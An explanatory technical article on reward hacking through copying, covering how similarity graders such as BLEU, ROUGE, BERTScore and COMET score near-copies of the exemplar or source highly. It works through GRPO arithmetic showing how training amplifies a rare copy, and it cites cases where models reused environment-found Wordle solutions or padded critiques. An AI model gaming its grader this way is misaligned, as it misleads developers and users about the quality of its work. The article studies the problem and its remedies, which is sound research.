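# How models exploit graders that score similarity to an exemplar by copying

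## Why a copy can score best

Summaries, translations, computer programs and pictures rarely have one right answer, so developers of AI models often grade them by comparing them with an example of good work, called the *exemplar* (many fields say "reference"). A *similarity grader* is any program that gives a model's output a higher score the closer it is to the exemplar. Most of these tasks also have a *source*, which is the material the model has to transform, such as the article to summarize or the picture to edit.

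Grading by similarity to an exemplar is cheap and fast, and it often works well for comparing one system with another. But it is vulnerable to the *near-copy*, an output that reproduces the exemplar or the source with little or no work added. An exact copy of the exemplar is as similar to it as an output can be, so a near-copy can outscore a good original answer. A *reference-copying exploit* occurs when a model gets a high score with a near-copy on a task that called for something else.

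### How graders measure likeness

The oldest scores still in wide use count shared words. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) scores machine translation on the premise that a translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. For each length from one to four words, it calculates what share of the output's runs of consecutive words (n-grams) also occur in a reference translation, then combines the four shares into one number between 0 and 1. ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, also measures how much of the reference the output covers. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of consecutive words.

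Learned text metrics do not require identical words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares words by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each word in its context, so a synonym earns partial credit. On the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore matched human judgments more closely than existing metrics did.

Embeddings work for pictures too. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) adapted image generators to a particular subject, such as one dog or backpack, using three to five photographs of it. To check that the generated pictures still showed the same subject, they turned each picture into a vector and averaged the cosine of the angle between vectors over all pairs of generated and real pictures. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. They used two networks to make the vectors,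 which gave two scores, CLIP-I and DINO. Face-likeness scores use the same arithmetic with a face-recognition network.

A language model can also act as judge by comparing an answer with the reference. OpenAI's *Graders*, a developer guide to a feature the company is phasing out, includes a sample instruction for such a judge to give 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 for an answer somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 for anything else.

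A grader can compare what programs do instead of how they are written. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models a reference program and asked for a faster version to run on graphics processors. Its grader runs both programs on five random inputs, compares the outputs, and then times them. The outputs must agree, but the programs don't need to share any lines of code.

### The peak and what lies around it

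Most of these scores are defined so that a copy of the exemplar gets the maximum. An output identical to the reference matches every n-gram. Identical vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible value. A copy of a deterministic program matches the original's output on all five inputs, and would on any others. OpenAI's sample instruction states in the prompt that matching the exemplar earns the top score. Learned metrics that developers fit to human ratings are a partial exception, because the way they are calculated doesn't guarantee a copy the top score.

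Good work can score far below a copy of the exemplar. Papineni and colleagues noted that a sentence typically has many "perfect" translations, and in their tests a human translator scored only 0.2571 against two reference translations and 0.3468 against four. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (2020) reports that one human translation of a news test set got a BLEU score of 17.1 out of 100 against another. A copy of either translation would score 100 against that translation.

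The effect is milder with photographs. Ruiz and colleagues found that real pictures of the subject averaged 0.774 on DINO and 0.885 on CLIP-I, and they treated these scores as the upper bound that a generator can approach. Suppose a subject has four photographs that resemble one another at that average rate. An exact copy of one would score 1 on DINO against itself and 0.774 against each of the other three, for an average of 0.83. That exceeds the supposed bound and is well above the 0.696 of the best generator they tested.

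BLEU's designers guarded against some degenerate outputs. They capped the credit for repeated words, so that "the the the the the the the" could not score perfectly, and they penalized very short outputs. A copy passes both checks because it has the right length and adds no repetition. The designers also warned that BLEU needs to agree with human judgment only on average over a test corpus, because scores on individual sentences often differ from it. They did not vouch for using the score on individual outputs, as a training reward does.

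### A worked example

In a paraphrasing task, the source might be "How do I learn to cook quickly?" and the hidden reference might be "How can I learn to cook quickly?" An honest paraphrase might be "What is the fastest way to pick up cooking?"

ROUGE-1 counts the words that the output and the reference share, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Precision is this count divided by the number of words in the output, and recall is the count divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the shared count divided by the sum of both lengths.

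| Output | Words | Shared with the reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied source | 7 | 6 (how, I, learn, to, cook, quickly) | 6/7 | 6/7 | 12/14 = 0.857 |
| Honest paraphrase | 9 | 1 (to) | 1/9 | 1/7 | 2/16 = 0.125 |

The copied question involves no rewording, yet it scores almost seven times as high as the paraphrase. Some versions of ROUGE reduce words to their stems first, so that "cooking" matches "cook", but this only raises the paraphrase to 0.25. The gap is wider under BLEU, where the copy gets 0.64 and the paraphrase gets zero because it shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference. "How can I learn to cook slowly?", which means nearly the opposite of the reference, also scores 0.857 on ROUGE-1.

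The reference here is a poor paraphrase, barely different from the source, but datasets contain plenty of such pairs. A grader measures only an answer's distance from the exemplar, so it cannot detect that a better answer exists.

### How training finds the peak

A flawed score does limited damage when people only use it to compare finished systems, but reinforcement learning makes the score a target. The developer samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring outputs more likely.

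DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with 16 outputs per question. Each output *i* gets an advantage, computed from its reward *r* and the rewards of its group:

A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

As *COPO* (2025) puts the rule, training raises the probability of samples above the group average and lowers the probability of those below it.

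Suppose 15 of the 16 outputs for the cooking question are honest paraphrases that score 0.125 and one is the copied source, which scores 0.857. The group mean is 0.171 and the standard deviation is 0.177, so the copy has an advantage of +3.87 and each paraphrase has −0.26. The size of the gap doesn't matter here, because each score's difference from the mean is divided by the standard deviation. A lone copy that scored a hundredth of a point above 15 equally scored paraphrases would have the same +3.87 advantage.

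Training does not easily undo copying once it takes hold. If copying spreads until all 16 outputs are identical, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) describes this loss of signal for any group with equal rewards. The only term left in the GRPO formula is a small penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. If a genuine paraphrase then appeared, it would score below average, and training would make paraphrases even rarer.

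All this depends on a copy appearing at least once among the samples. If the model copies one time in a hundred, a group of 16 samples contains a copy about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found a similar effect in 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Training amplified exploits that were rare at first, and with more samples per prompt, it took fewer steps for at least half of the outputs to exploit a loophole. Some models that rarely used the loophole at first reached that point sooner than models that used it more, so the starting rate alone did not determine the timing. The loopholes were in a coding environment, not a similarity score, so the result applies to copying only by analogy.

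Drawing more samples helps little when a model's starting probability of producing the desired output is close to zero. When Ouyang and colleagues drew 100 samples per task from DeepSeek-V3, without further training, they got no correct program for any of a group of 34 convolution tasks. Extra samples should likewise help little if the model has no means of producing a copy.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) formalizes it using a true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and a proxy reward, which training uses in its place. The proxy is misspecified when it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective, and hacking occurs when optimization moves the model toward outputs that maximize the proxy while true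 quality falls. The cooking example fits this definition because anyone who wanted a paraphrase would rank the two outputs the other way round. The survey ties this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. OpenAI advises developers to compare the grader's scores with human experts' ratings, because a model that has hacked its grader gets high scores from the grader and low ratings from the experts.

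### What the model can reach

The damage a similarity grader can do depends mostly on what the model knows about the exemplar. A model that maximizes its expected score will produce the output with the highest average similarity to all the exemplars that are possible given what it knows. This leads to four situations that call for different remedies.

The simplest case is an exemplar in the prompt. KernelBench's prompt includes the program that the grader will run for comparison, and DreamBooth's generators learn from the same photographs that their outputs are later compared with. Only one exemplar is possible and the model already has it, so returning a copy gets the best score if the grader measures only similarity.

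In other tasks the exemplar is hidden but *the source resembles it*. A paraphrase model cannot see the reference paraphrase, but the sentence it has to rephrase closely resembles that reference, so copying the sentence is likely to score well. *Polly Want a Cracker* (Mao and Lee, 2019) found that copying the source unchanged beat the best published paraphrase models on some standard scores. It did badly on a set of image captions, where the references differ much more from the sources. In image editing, an unedited picture can also score well because it resembles the reference.

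Sometimes a model can recover the hidden exemplar, either because its training data contained it or because there is a copy somewhere in the working environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment with the word-guessing game Wordle in which models could find the solution in their environment. Each model played series of ten games and kept a memory from one game to the next. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the solution, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again in later games. The models were not trained between games, so memory within the series was enough to sustain this behavior.

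Finally, *the model may have no access to the exemplar*. Because many exemplars are possible, its best strategy is to learn their usual features, such as length, tone and stock openings. Developers often want this, but the model can still exploit the similarity score in ways other than copying. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and rewarded for matching human ones. The first version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the human points that the output covered. Extra critiques could raise this score but never lower it, so the model produced far too many, and its benchmark results got worse. A later version balanced recall against precision, and after long training the model began repeating identical critiques.

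A grader can also reward replies for being better than a reference answer instead of for resembling it. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model for empathetic conversation, using as the reward the estimated probability that the model's reply was better than a fixed reference reply. A copy should only tie with the reference under this rule, so it would no longer score highest. Reward hacking still occurred, but it began after about 4,000 samples, compared with about 3,000 when the same reward model scored replies without a reference.

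### When copying is the right answer

Many tasks call for a copy. A quotation has to match the original word for word. When a model extracts a person's name and email address from a document, OpenAI's guide recommends requiring an exact match for the address but tolerating small misspellings in the name. A mathematics problem has one final answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* rewarded the model for matching it.

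Light edits are harder to judge, because most of the source should survive. Suppose the task is to correct one misspelled word in a 200-word paragraph. The corrected paragraph scores 1 on ROUGE-1 and the untouched source scores 0.995. Both should score high on preservation, but as an absolute grade, 0.995 suggests near-perfect work even though the untouched source fails the task. The model can still learn from the difference under GRPO, because the formula rescales even tiny gaps, but only if at least one sample in the group makes the correction.

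A copy's high score is an exploit only when the task required a change that the copy lacks. *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (2022) makes that requirement explicit for paraphrases, which must keep the meaning of the input but differ from it in wording or syntax. In KernelBench, an unchanged copy of the reference program counts as correct, but the benchmark's main measure also requires the new program to run faster, so the copy gains nothing on that measure. For pictures of a given subject, *BLIP-Diffusion* (2023) recommends reading the likeness scores together with a score for how well the image fits the text prompt, because a model that merely reproduces its training photographs does well on likeness and poorly on the prompt.

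## Summaries and paraphrases scored by word overlap, 2011–2022

In the mid-2010s, researchers began to train text generators directly on the word-overlap scores they had previously used only to compare finished systems. Summarization suited the method because large datasets already paired articles with human summaries. Most of these studies used CNN/Daily Mail, which has about 287,000 news articles for training, each with the bullet-point highlights the news site published beside it.

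Training on ROUGE led to reward hacking, but the best-documented result was broken prose, not copying. The heaviest copying came from a model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, with no exemplar in the reward. The clearest evidence that copying can earn a higher overlap score than doing the task comes from paraphrasing.

### Training summarizers on ROUGE

Summarizers are usually trained to predict each next word of a human summary. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) pointed out in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* that this penalizes valid summaries that use other words or another order. They added reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by the longest series of words it shares with the human summary in the same order, with gaps allowed. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling from its predicted probabilities and another by always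 taking the most likely word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher than the other, and less likely if it scored lower.

They trained one model on word prediction, one on the ROUGE-L reward, and one on a mixture:

mixed loss = γ × reinforcement loss + (1 − γ) × word-prediction loss

"A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization" (2017) combined two training losses, with a weight γ of 0.9984 on the loss that rewarded word overlap and 0.0016 on the loss for word prediction. Because γ also compensates for the losses' different magnitudes, word prediction had more influence than its weight suggests. Paid online raters then scored the summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, with five raters per summary.

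| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Of the three models Paulus and colleagues compared, the one trained only on the ROUGE reward had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. Its most common fault was a series of truncated sentences toward the end. One summary of a motor-racing story ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the model trained only on word prediction and 44.00 for the model trained on both. A stray word raises the score if it also occurs in the reference, and ROUGE does not measure grammar. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the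 summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

This was reward hacking, but not by copying the reference. The racing summary opened with two sentences copied almost word for word from the article, but the other two models also copied phrases from it, and the raters gave low marks to the model with the fragments.

Training partly on word prediction fixed the problem for Paulus and colleagues, but it didn't always work. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) started with a stronger summarizer and also trained it partly on word prediction. Their ROUGE-L reward raised the ROUGE-L score from 37.44 to 41.60, but readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 in a test with three raters and 50 articles. The summaries often began sensibly and then turned into nonsense.

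ROUGE works poorly as a reward partly because a reward has to rank individual summaries of the same article, and ROUGE, like BLEU, is reliable only as an average over many texts. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured the problem with human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 articles. The correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was only about 0.26 to 0.30, depending on the version of ROUGE and the type of correlation. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the best two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good were good by this standard, and ROUGE-1 missed 57% of the good ones. Comparing embeddings from BERT, a widely used language model, raised the 39% slightly, to 44%.

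Scialom and colleagues found even weaker correlations, 0.12 to 0.14 for readability and 0.18 for relevance, in the ratings that Paulus and colleagues collected.

Both teams built better rewards. Böhm and colleagues trained a network to predict the human ratings from the article and the summary, without a reference summary. They replaced ROUGE-L with this network as the reward in an existing system that selects and rephrases sentences. The system's ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but its average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 out of 3. The rating difference was statistically significant, although the test had only 20 articles and three raters.

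Scialom and colleagues turned sentences from the article into questions by blanking out names, then measured how well a question-answering program could recover the names from the summary. A reward that combined this measure with ROUGE-L raised relevance from 5.82 to 6.21 and left readability nearly unchanged at 6.96.

These studies give little sign that readers objected to copying. In the ratings that Scialom and colleagues reanalyzed, summaries with more phrases that weren't in the article scored slightly lower on readability and relevance. Some of those new phrases may have been garbled, since the sample included the model that wrote fragments. Böhm and colleagues also noted that an earlier system that was rewarded for using new words had scored below the best systems on ROUGE and human ratings.

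Copying also scored well on ROUGE. Paulus and colleagues reported a ROUGE-1 score of 39.2 for the first three sentences of each article, compared with 38.30 for the model trained on word prediction. The CNN/Daily Mail highlights, which serve as the hidden exemplars, reuse much of the articles' wording, so the source text is already close to them.

### Copying learned from human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, removed the exemplar from the reward. Paid labelers read a news article or a Reddit post with four candidate summaries and picked the best one. The researchers used 60,000 of these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that estimates how much people would like a given summary. They then trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to score well on the reward model, with a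 penalty for drifting far from the original GPT-2. They kept collecting labelers' choices as the model changed.

They called the resulting model a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, although its design included nothing specifically for copying. It was selective about what it copied. Across all Reddit posts, 28.3% of its summaries began with the post's first three words, but this fell to 0.2% for posts that opened with filler such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the selectiveness may not have come from the reward.

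Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the copier's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only claims the source supported. For a model trained to imitate the human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. Labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but were told nothing about copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and its copies were accurate, so the labelers' choices reinforced copying.

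Accuracy doesn't fully explain why labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summaries even more often, 97% and 89% of the time, and to the model's summaries 55% and 60% of the time.

The other explanation is that copying is easy to approve, because a labeler can recognize a copied sentence at a glance but has to read carefully to check a paraphrase. The researchers suspected that some labelers used copying as a shortcut, and they failed to catch this because collecting judgments during training made quality control harder. On the Reddit task, labelers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement among the researchers themselves and 25% expected from random guessing.

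Copying can therefore arise without a similarity grader, wherever sentences from the source make acceptable answers and the judge has no reason to mark them down. On news articles, ROUGE-1 would have ranked this copier (37.4) below the model that imitated human summaries (39.5), but the first three sentences of the article scored higher than both (40.4).

When preference training started from the imitating model, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. The small 2019 model paraphrased badly, so it had to trade accuracy for original wording. Its results are weak evidence of how much a far more capable model would have to make the same trade.

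Summarization research has since turned to rewards for specific qualities. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, and used the judgments to train a summarizer. None of these criteria penalizes copying sentences from the article, so a developer who wants new wording still has to ask for it separately.

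### Parroted paraphrases

A paraphrase identical to its source is a failure, though a summary made of copied sentences can still be useful. Mao and Lee submitted the input unchanged, which they called parroting, to test how it scored on standard metrics. Besides BLEU, they used METEOR, which also credits matching word stems and synonyms, and TER, which is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length. Lower TER is better.

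| Dataset | Score | Copied input | Best published system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | BLEU | 41.59 | 43.54 |
| Quora questions | METEOR | 38.60 | 33.6 |
| Quora questions | TER (lower is better) | 45.22 | 39.5 |
| Twitter | BLEU | 65.26 | 45.74 |
| Twitter | METEOR | 41.73 | 20.18 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 19.0 | 44.0 |
| Image captions | METEOR | 23.9 | 34.7 |
| Image captions | TER (lower is better) | 70.4 | 37.1 |

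On the Twitter dataset, copying the input beat published results by a wide margin on both metrics that allowed a comparison. On Quora, it beat them only on METEOR, and did slightly worse on BLEU and worse on TER. These comparisons are inexact because the earlier papers did not specify which sentences they tested on, so Mao and Lee scored the copies on the full Quora and Twitter datasets and repeated the test on random samples. The lowest BLEU score across 250 Twitter samples was 74.01.

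On the Twitter data, Mao and Lee could delete the first 42% of each input and the remaining text would still beat the best published BLEU score. They could delete 56% and still beat the best METEOR score. These outputs were neither paraphrases nor complete sentences.

The captions suggest that a dataset can make copying score badly simply because its references are not true paraphrases, which is an unattractive way to protect against copying. Two captions of the same picture differ in wording partly because they describe different things. Human raters gave the caption pairs 3.38 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.82 for the Quora pairs.

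*Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* (Niu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on Quora questions, copying the input scored highest on every metric except BERT-iBLEU, which the paper introduced. Copying scored 30.4 on BLEU and 65.7 on ROUGE-1, while a model trained on labeled paraphrases scored 22.3 and 55.8. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred another system to the trained model, though that system scored only 14.1 on BLEU.

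On a second dataset, ParaNMT, which pairs English sentences with machine translations of their Czech counterparts, the copy scored 18.4 on BLEU and 54.4 on ROUGE-1. It scored below every system except one, which had been trained on Quora questions and transferred badly. This version of the dataset included only pairs whose target differed in syntax from the source, which excluded many of the pairs on which a copy would have scored well.

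The filter only partly explains the copy's low rank on ParaNMT, because the scoring also favored the models. Each model produced ten candidates, and Niu and colleagues kept the one that best matched the reference, while the copy was a single candidate. The low rank is therefore weak evidence that overlap scores can be safe on well-chosen data.

### The first corrections

In *Collecting Highly Parallel Data for Paraphrase Evaluation* (2011), Chen and Dolan observed that a paraphrasing program would score best under BLEU by returning its input unchanged. This was long before anyone measured the weakness on these datasets. To fix it, they also measured how similar a paraphrase was to its source. Four scores from 2011 to 2020 apply this idea in different ways.

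*PINC* (Paraphrase In N-gram Changes) measures only how much an output differs from the source:

PINC = average, for n = 1 to 4, of 1 − (n-grams shared with the source / n-grams in the output)

A copy of the source gets a PINC score of 0, and an output with none of the source's words gets 1. PINC doesn't measure meaning, so Chen and Dolan reported it beside BLEU. They also made BLEU fairer by collecting more references. They paid people to describe short video clips in one sentence and got an average of 41 English descriptions per clip, so a good paraphrase had many chances to match. They kept the two scores separate because the importance of each depends on the application. In a writing assistant, for example, preserving the meaning might matter more than novelty.

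*iBLEU* puts both comparisons into one number. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, wanted a score that they could optimize directly when they paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back:

iBLEU = α × BLEU against the references − (1 − α) × BLEU against the source

The weight α determines how much copying lowers the score. When α is 0.9, a common choice, a complete copy loses 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

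*SARI*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a score for simplification, the task of rewriting a text in plainer language. Much of the source should survive there, so a flat penalty on overlap would be wrong. SARI instead compares the edits that a system made with the edits in the references:

SARI = (F_add + F_keep + P_delete) / 3

F_add is an F1 score for the n-grams that the output adds, and F_keep is an F1 score for the n-grams it keeps from the source. P_delete is the share of deleted n-grams that the references also leave out. The score uses only precision for deletions to avoid encouraging systems to delete too much. An output that copies the source adds and deletes nothing, so it can earn credit only through F_keep.

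*BERT-iBLEU* dispenses with references. Niu and colleagues measured meaning with BERTScore between the output and the source, and copying with self-BLEU, the BLEU score of the output against the source:

BERT-iBLEU = (β + 1) / (β / BERTScore + 1 / (1 − self-BLEU))

BERT-iBLEU scores a paraphrase with a weighted harmonic mean of two parts: its BERTScore against the source, which measures similarity in meaning, and one minus its BLEU score against the source, which measures difference in wording. The weight β is set to 4 to favor meaning. A harmonic mean falls to zero when either part does, so a perfect copy of the source gets 0 despite its perfect BERTScore.

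The cooking question from the previous section shows how these formulas differ. The source is "How do I learn to cook quickly?" and the reference is "How can I learn to cook quickly?" The table compares a copy of the source, a one-word change ("How do I learn to cook fast?") and an honest paraphrase ("What is the fastest way to pick up cooking?"). The calculations ignore capitals and punctuation, set α to 0.9 for iBLEU, and give SARI no credit for an operation that is absent from an output. For BERT-iBLEU, they assume BERTScores of 0.98 for the one-word change and 0.90 for the honest paraphrase.

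| Score | Copied source | One word changed | Honest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, uncorrected | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0 |
| PINC | 0 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| iBLEU | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0 |
| SARI | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| BERT-iBLEU | 0 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

iBLEU and SARI lower the copy's score but still rank it first. Both depend on the reference, which is itself nearly a copy of the source. The copy's iBLEU score would fall below zero only if α were under about 0.61, and a weight that low would also punish paraphrases for keeping names and technical terms. SARI's low score for the honest paraphrase is partly a matter of purpose, since the score rewards the particular edits found in simplifications of a text.

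PINC and BERT-iBLEU rank the outputs correctly here, but both can reward bad paraphrases. PINC would give a perfect score to an unrelated sentence about train timetables. BERT-iBLEU gives a complete copy a score of 0, but changing one word raises the score to 0.54. A change that alters the meaning can score almost as well. "How do I learn to cook slowly?" has the same self-BLEU and, assuming a BERTScore of 0.95, would get 0.53. Niu and colleagues reported that their own system made this kind of error when it turned a question about how to gain weight into one about how to lose it.

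Their human evaluation supports the new score. When two raters agreed on which of two paraphrases was better, BERT-iBLEU scored the same one higher 68.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% for BLEU, 39.4% for iBLEU and 21.8% for ROUGE-1. The raters' instructions stated that copying is not paraphrasing and that an identical sentence is a bad answer. This is a sensible definition of the task, which Ziegler and colleagues had not given their labelers, but it means that the raters, like the score, were set up to penalize copying. Niu and colleagues also used BERT-iBLEU to choose training examples for their system, which partly explains the system's high score of 83.1 on Quora.

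The iBLEU figures need more caution. The copy's reported score on Quora is 24.3, the highest in the comparison. But a copy's BLEU score against its source is 100, so with α at 0.9 its iBLEU should be 0.9 × 30.4 − 0.1 × 100, or 17.4. The published figure probably makes iBLEU seem more lenient toward copying than it is.

A correction can also take its standard from the data. Patil, Singh and Joshi (2022), in *Understanding Metrics for Paraphrasing*, proposed ROUGE-P, which starts from the share of the source's words that the output retains and multiplies it by factors for novelty, fluency and length. The novelty factor compares *s*, the output's ROUGE-L score against the source, with *b*, the average for the dataset's own reference paraphrases. Whenever *s* is greater than *b*, the factor is:

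novelty factor = 1 − ((*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*))²

The penalty applies only to outputs closer to the source than a typical reference, and an exact copy loses its whole score. On a set of paired news sentences, where *b* was 0.66, Patil and colleagues tested a model they had trained to stay very close to its input. It scored 43.66 on BLEU, well above the 31.7 for a model of the same size that paraphrased normally. The near-copier's PINC was only 0.14, and its ROUGE-P was 0.23, compared with a ROUGE-P of 0.63 for the normal model. The unchanged source sentences scored 47.45 on BLEU against the references, higher than any of the models.

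Patil and colleagues also found a weakness in PINC. To make the paraphrases more novel, they pushed their models to reorder sentences, for instance by moving the end to the front. PINC barely changed for one model and fell from 0.417 to 0.392 for another, because most short phrases survive when whole clauses change places.

The reordering didn't raise ROUGE-P scores either, which fell from 0.63 to 0.62 for the first model and from 0.64 to 0.60 for the second. ROUGE-P also still measures meaning by shared words. The genuine cooking paraphrase keeps one of the source's seven words, so its ROUGE-P score cannot exceed 0.14.

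## Translation scored by learned metrics, 2022–2026

BLEU gives almost no credit to an untranslated sentence, because a German sentence shares little with its English reference beyond names and numbers. Copying the input, which beat published paraphrase systems, therefore fails in translation when the grader counts matching words. But translation researchers have largely replaced BLEU with neural networks trained on human ratings, because these agree much better with human judgment. The networks compare meaning across languages, and some use no reference. They can score an untranslated sentence as highly as an excellent translation.

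### How COMET compares three texts

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, introduced a metric that reads the source, the output and the reference. It passes each text separately through XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on many languages, and averages the resulting word embeddings into one vector per text. Sentences with the same meaning should get similar vectors whatever language they are in. If *s*, *h* and *r* are the vectors for the source, the output and the reference, a second, smaller network receives this list:

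[*h*; *r*; *h* ⊙ *s*; *h* ⊙ *r*; |*h* − *s*|; |*h* − *r*|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors position by position, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference at each position. The smaller network learns to predict the score people gave the translation. Unbabel, the company behind COMET, trained versions on direct ratings, on error counts and on the amount of editing a translation needed (*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, 2020).

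When the output is an untranslated copy of the source, *h* equals *s*, so |*h* − *s*| is zero at every position, which indicates no loss of meaning. Only the comparison with the reference can lower the output's score, and it also reflects meaning more than language.

Rei and colleagues built a second version of COMET in which the problem follows directly from the formula. It measures the distance *d* between vectors and combines two distances:

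*f* = 2 × *d*(*r*, *h*) × *d*(*s*, *h*) / (*d*(*r*, *h*) + *d*(*s*, *h*))

score = 1 / (1 + *f*)

If the output is a copy of the source, *d*(*s*, *h*) = 0, so *f* is 0 and the score is 1, the maximum, however far the copy is from the reference.

The version with the smaller network gives copies no such guarantee, because it could learn from ratings to score untranslated text low. But it would need examples of untranslated text, and Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that the training data consists mostly of valid translations.

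*Quality estimation* means predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation. COMET-QE and its successor CometKiwi do this by leaving the reference out of COMET's input. They can score any sentence, which makes them useful where human translations are scarce. But when the output is a copy of the source, such a metric can only compare the source with itself.

### The copy-source test

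He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested how metrics score untranslated source text. They took 1,000 German–English sentence pairs from the 2021 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Each German sentence had two human translations. One served as the reference and the other as the "gold" output, which a sound metric should rate highly. A metric failed if the copied source scored at least as well as the gold output. The researchers ran the same test on 100 paragraphs from Chinese–English TED talks.

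The summarization test used 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The gold output was the site's own highlights, the references were ten newly written summaries per article, and the copy was the entire article. Higher scores are better in every row below.

| Task | Metric | Gold output | Copied source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, WMT | COMET | 0.531 | −0.079 |
| Translation, WMT | COMET-QE | 0.114 | 0.126 |
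| Translation, TED | COMET-QE | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| Summarization | COMET | −0.575 | −0.584 |
| Summarization | COMET-QE | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| Summarization | BERTScore, precision | 0.181 | −0.177 |
| Summarization | BERTScore, recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Summarization | BERTScore, F1 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Summarization | BARTScore, precision | −2.718 | −3.022 |
| Summarization | BARTScore, recall | −3.249 | −2.834 |
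| Summarization | BARTScore, F1 | −2.984 | −2.928 |
| Summarization | BARTScore, faithfulness | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| Summarization | UniEval, overall | 0.864 | 0.920 |

COMET-QE scored the untranslated copy slightly above the human translation, when it should have scored it far below. With a reference, COMET scored the copy 0.61 below the gold output. This protection depends on the source and reference being in different languages. In summarization, where the article and reference are both in English, COMET's scores for the copy and the gold output differed by less than 0.01.

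The other summarization failures have different causes. A copy of the whole article covers nearly all of the reference, so its BERTScore recall is high. BARTScore uses a language model to calculate how predictable one text is from another, averaged over the words. Its faithfulness version measures how predictable the output is from the source, which strongly favors a copy, and the averaging removes the penalty for length. Without averaging, the copy scored −166.25, below the gold summary's −82.95, but the unaveraged score would favor summaries that are too short.

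UniEval has a language model answer yes-or-no questions about a summary's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, but none about whether it is shorter than the article. He, Zhang and colleagues conceded that a complete article is not really worse than a summary on any of these four qualities.

### Output in the wrong language

An untranslated copy is one kind of wrong-language output. Zouhar and colleagues tested others on the 2022 version of COMET, which scores translations from 0 to 1 using a reference. They swapped one system's Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese translations of the same English sentences, so that COMET compared, for instance, a Ukrainian translation with a Russian reference. They also tried empty outputs and fluent but unrelated sentences in the right language.

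| Requested language | Correct language | Wrong language | Unrelated sentence | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.853 | Ukrainian 0.797, Chinese 0.536 | 0.463 | 0.316 |
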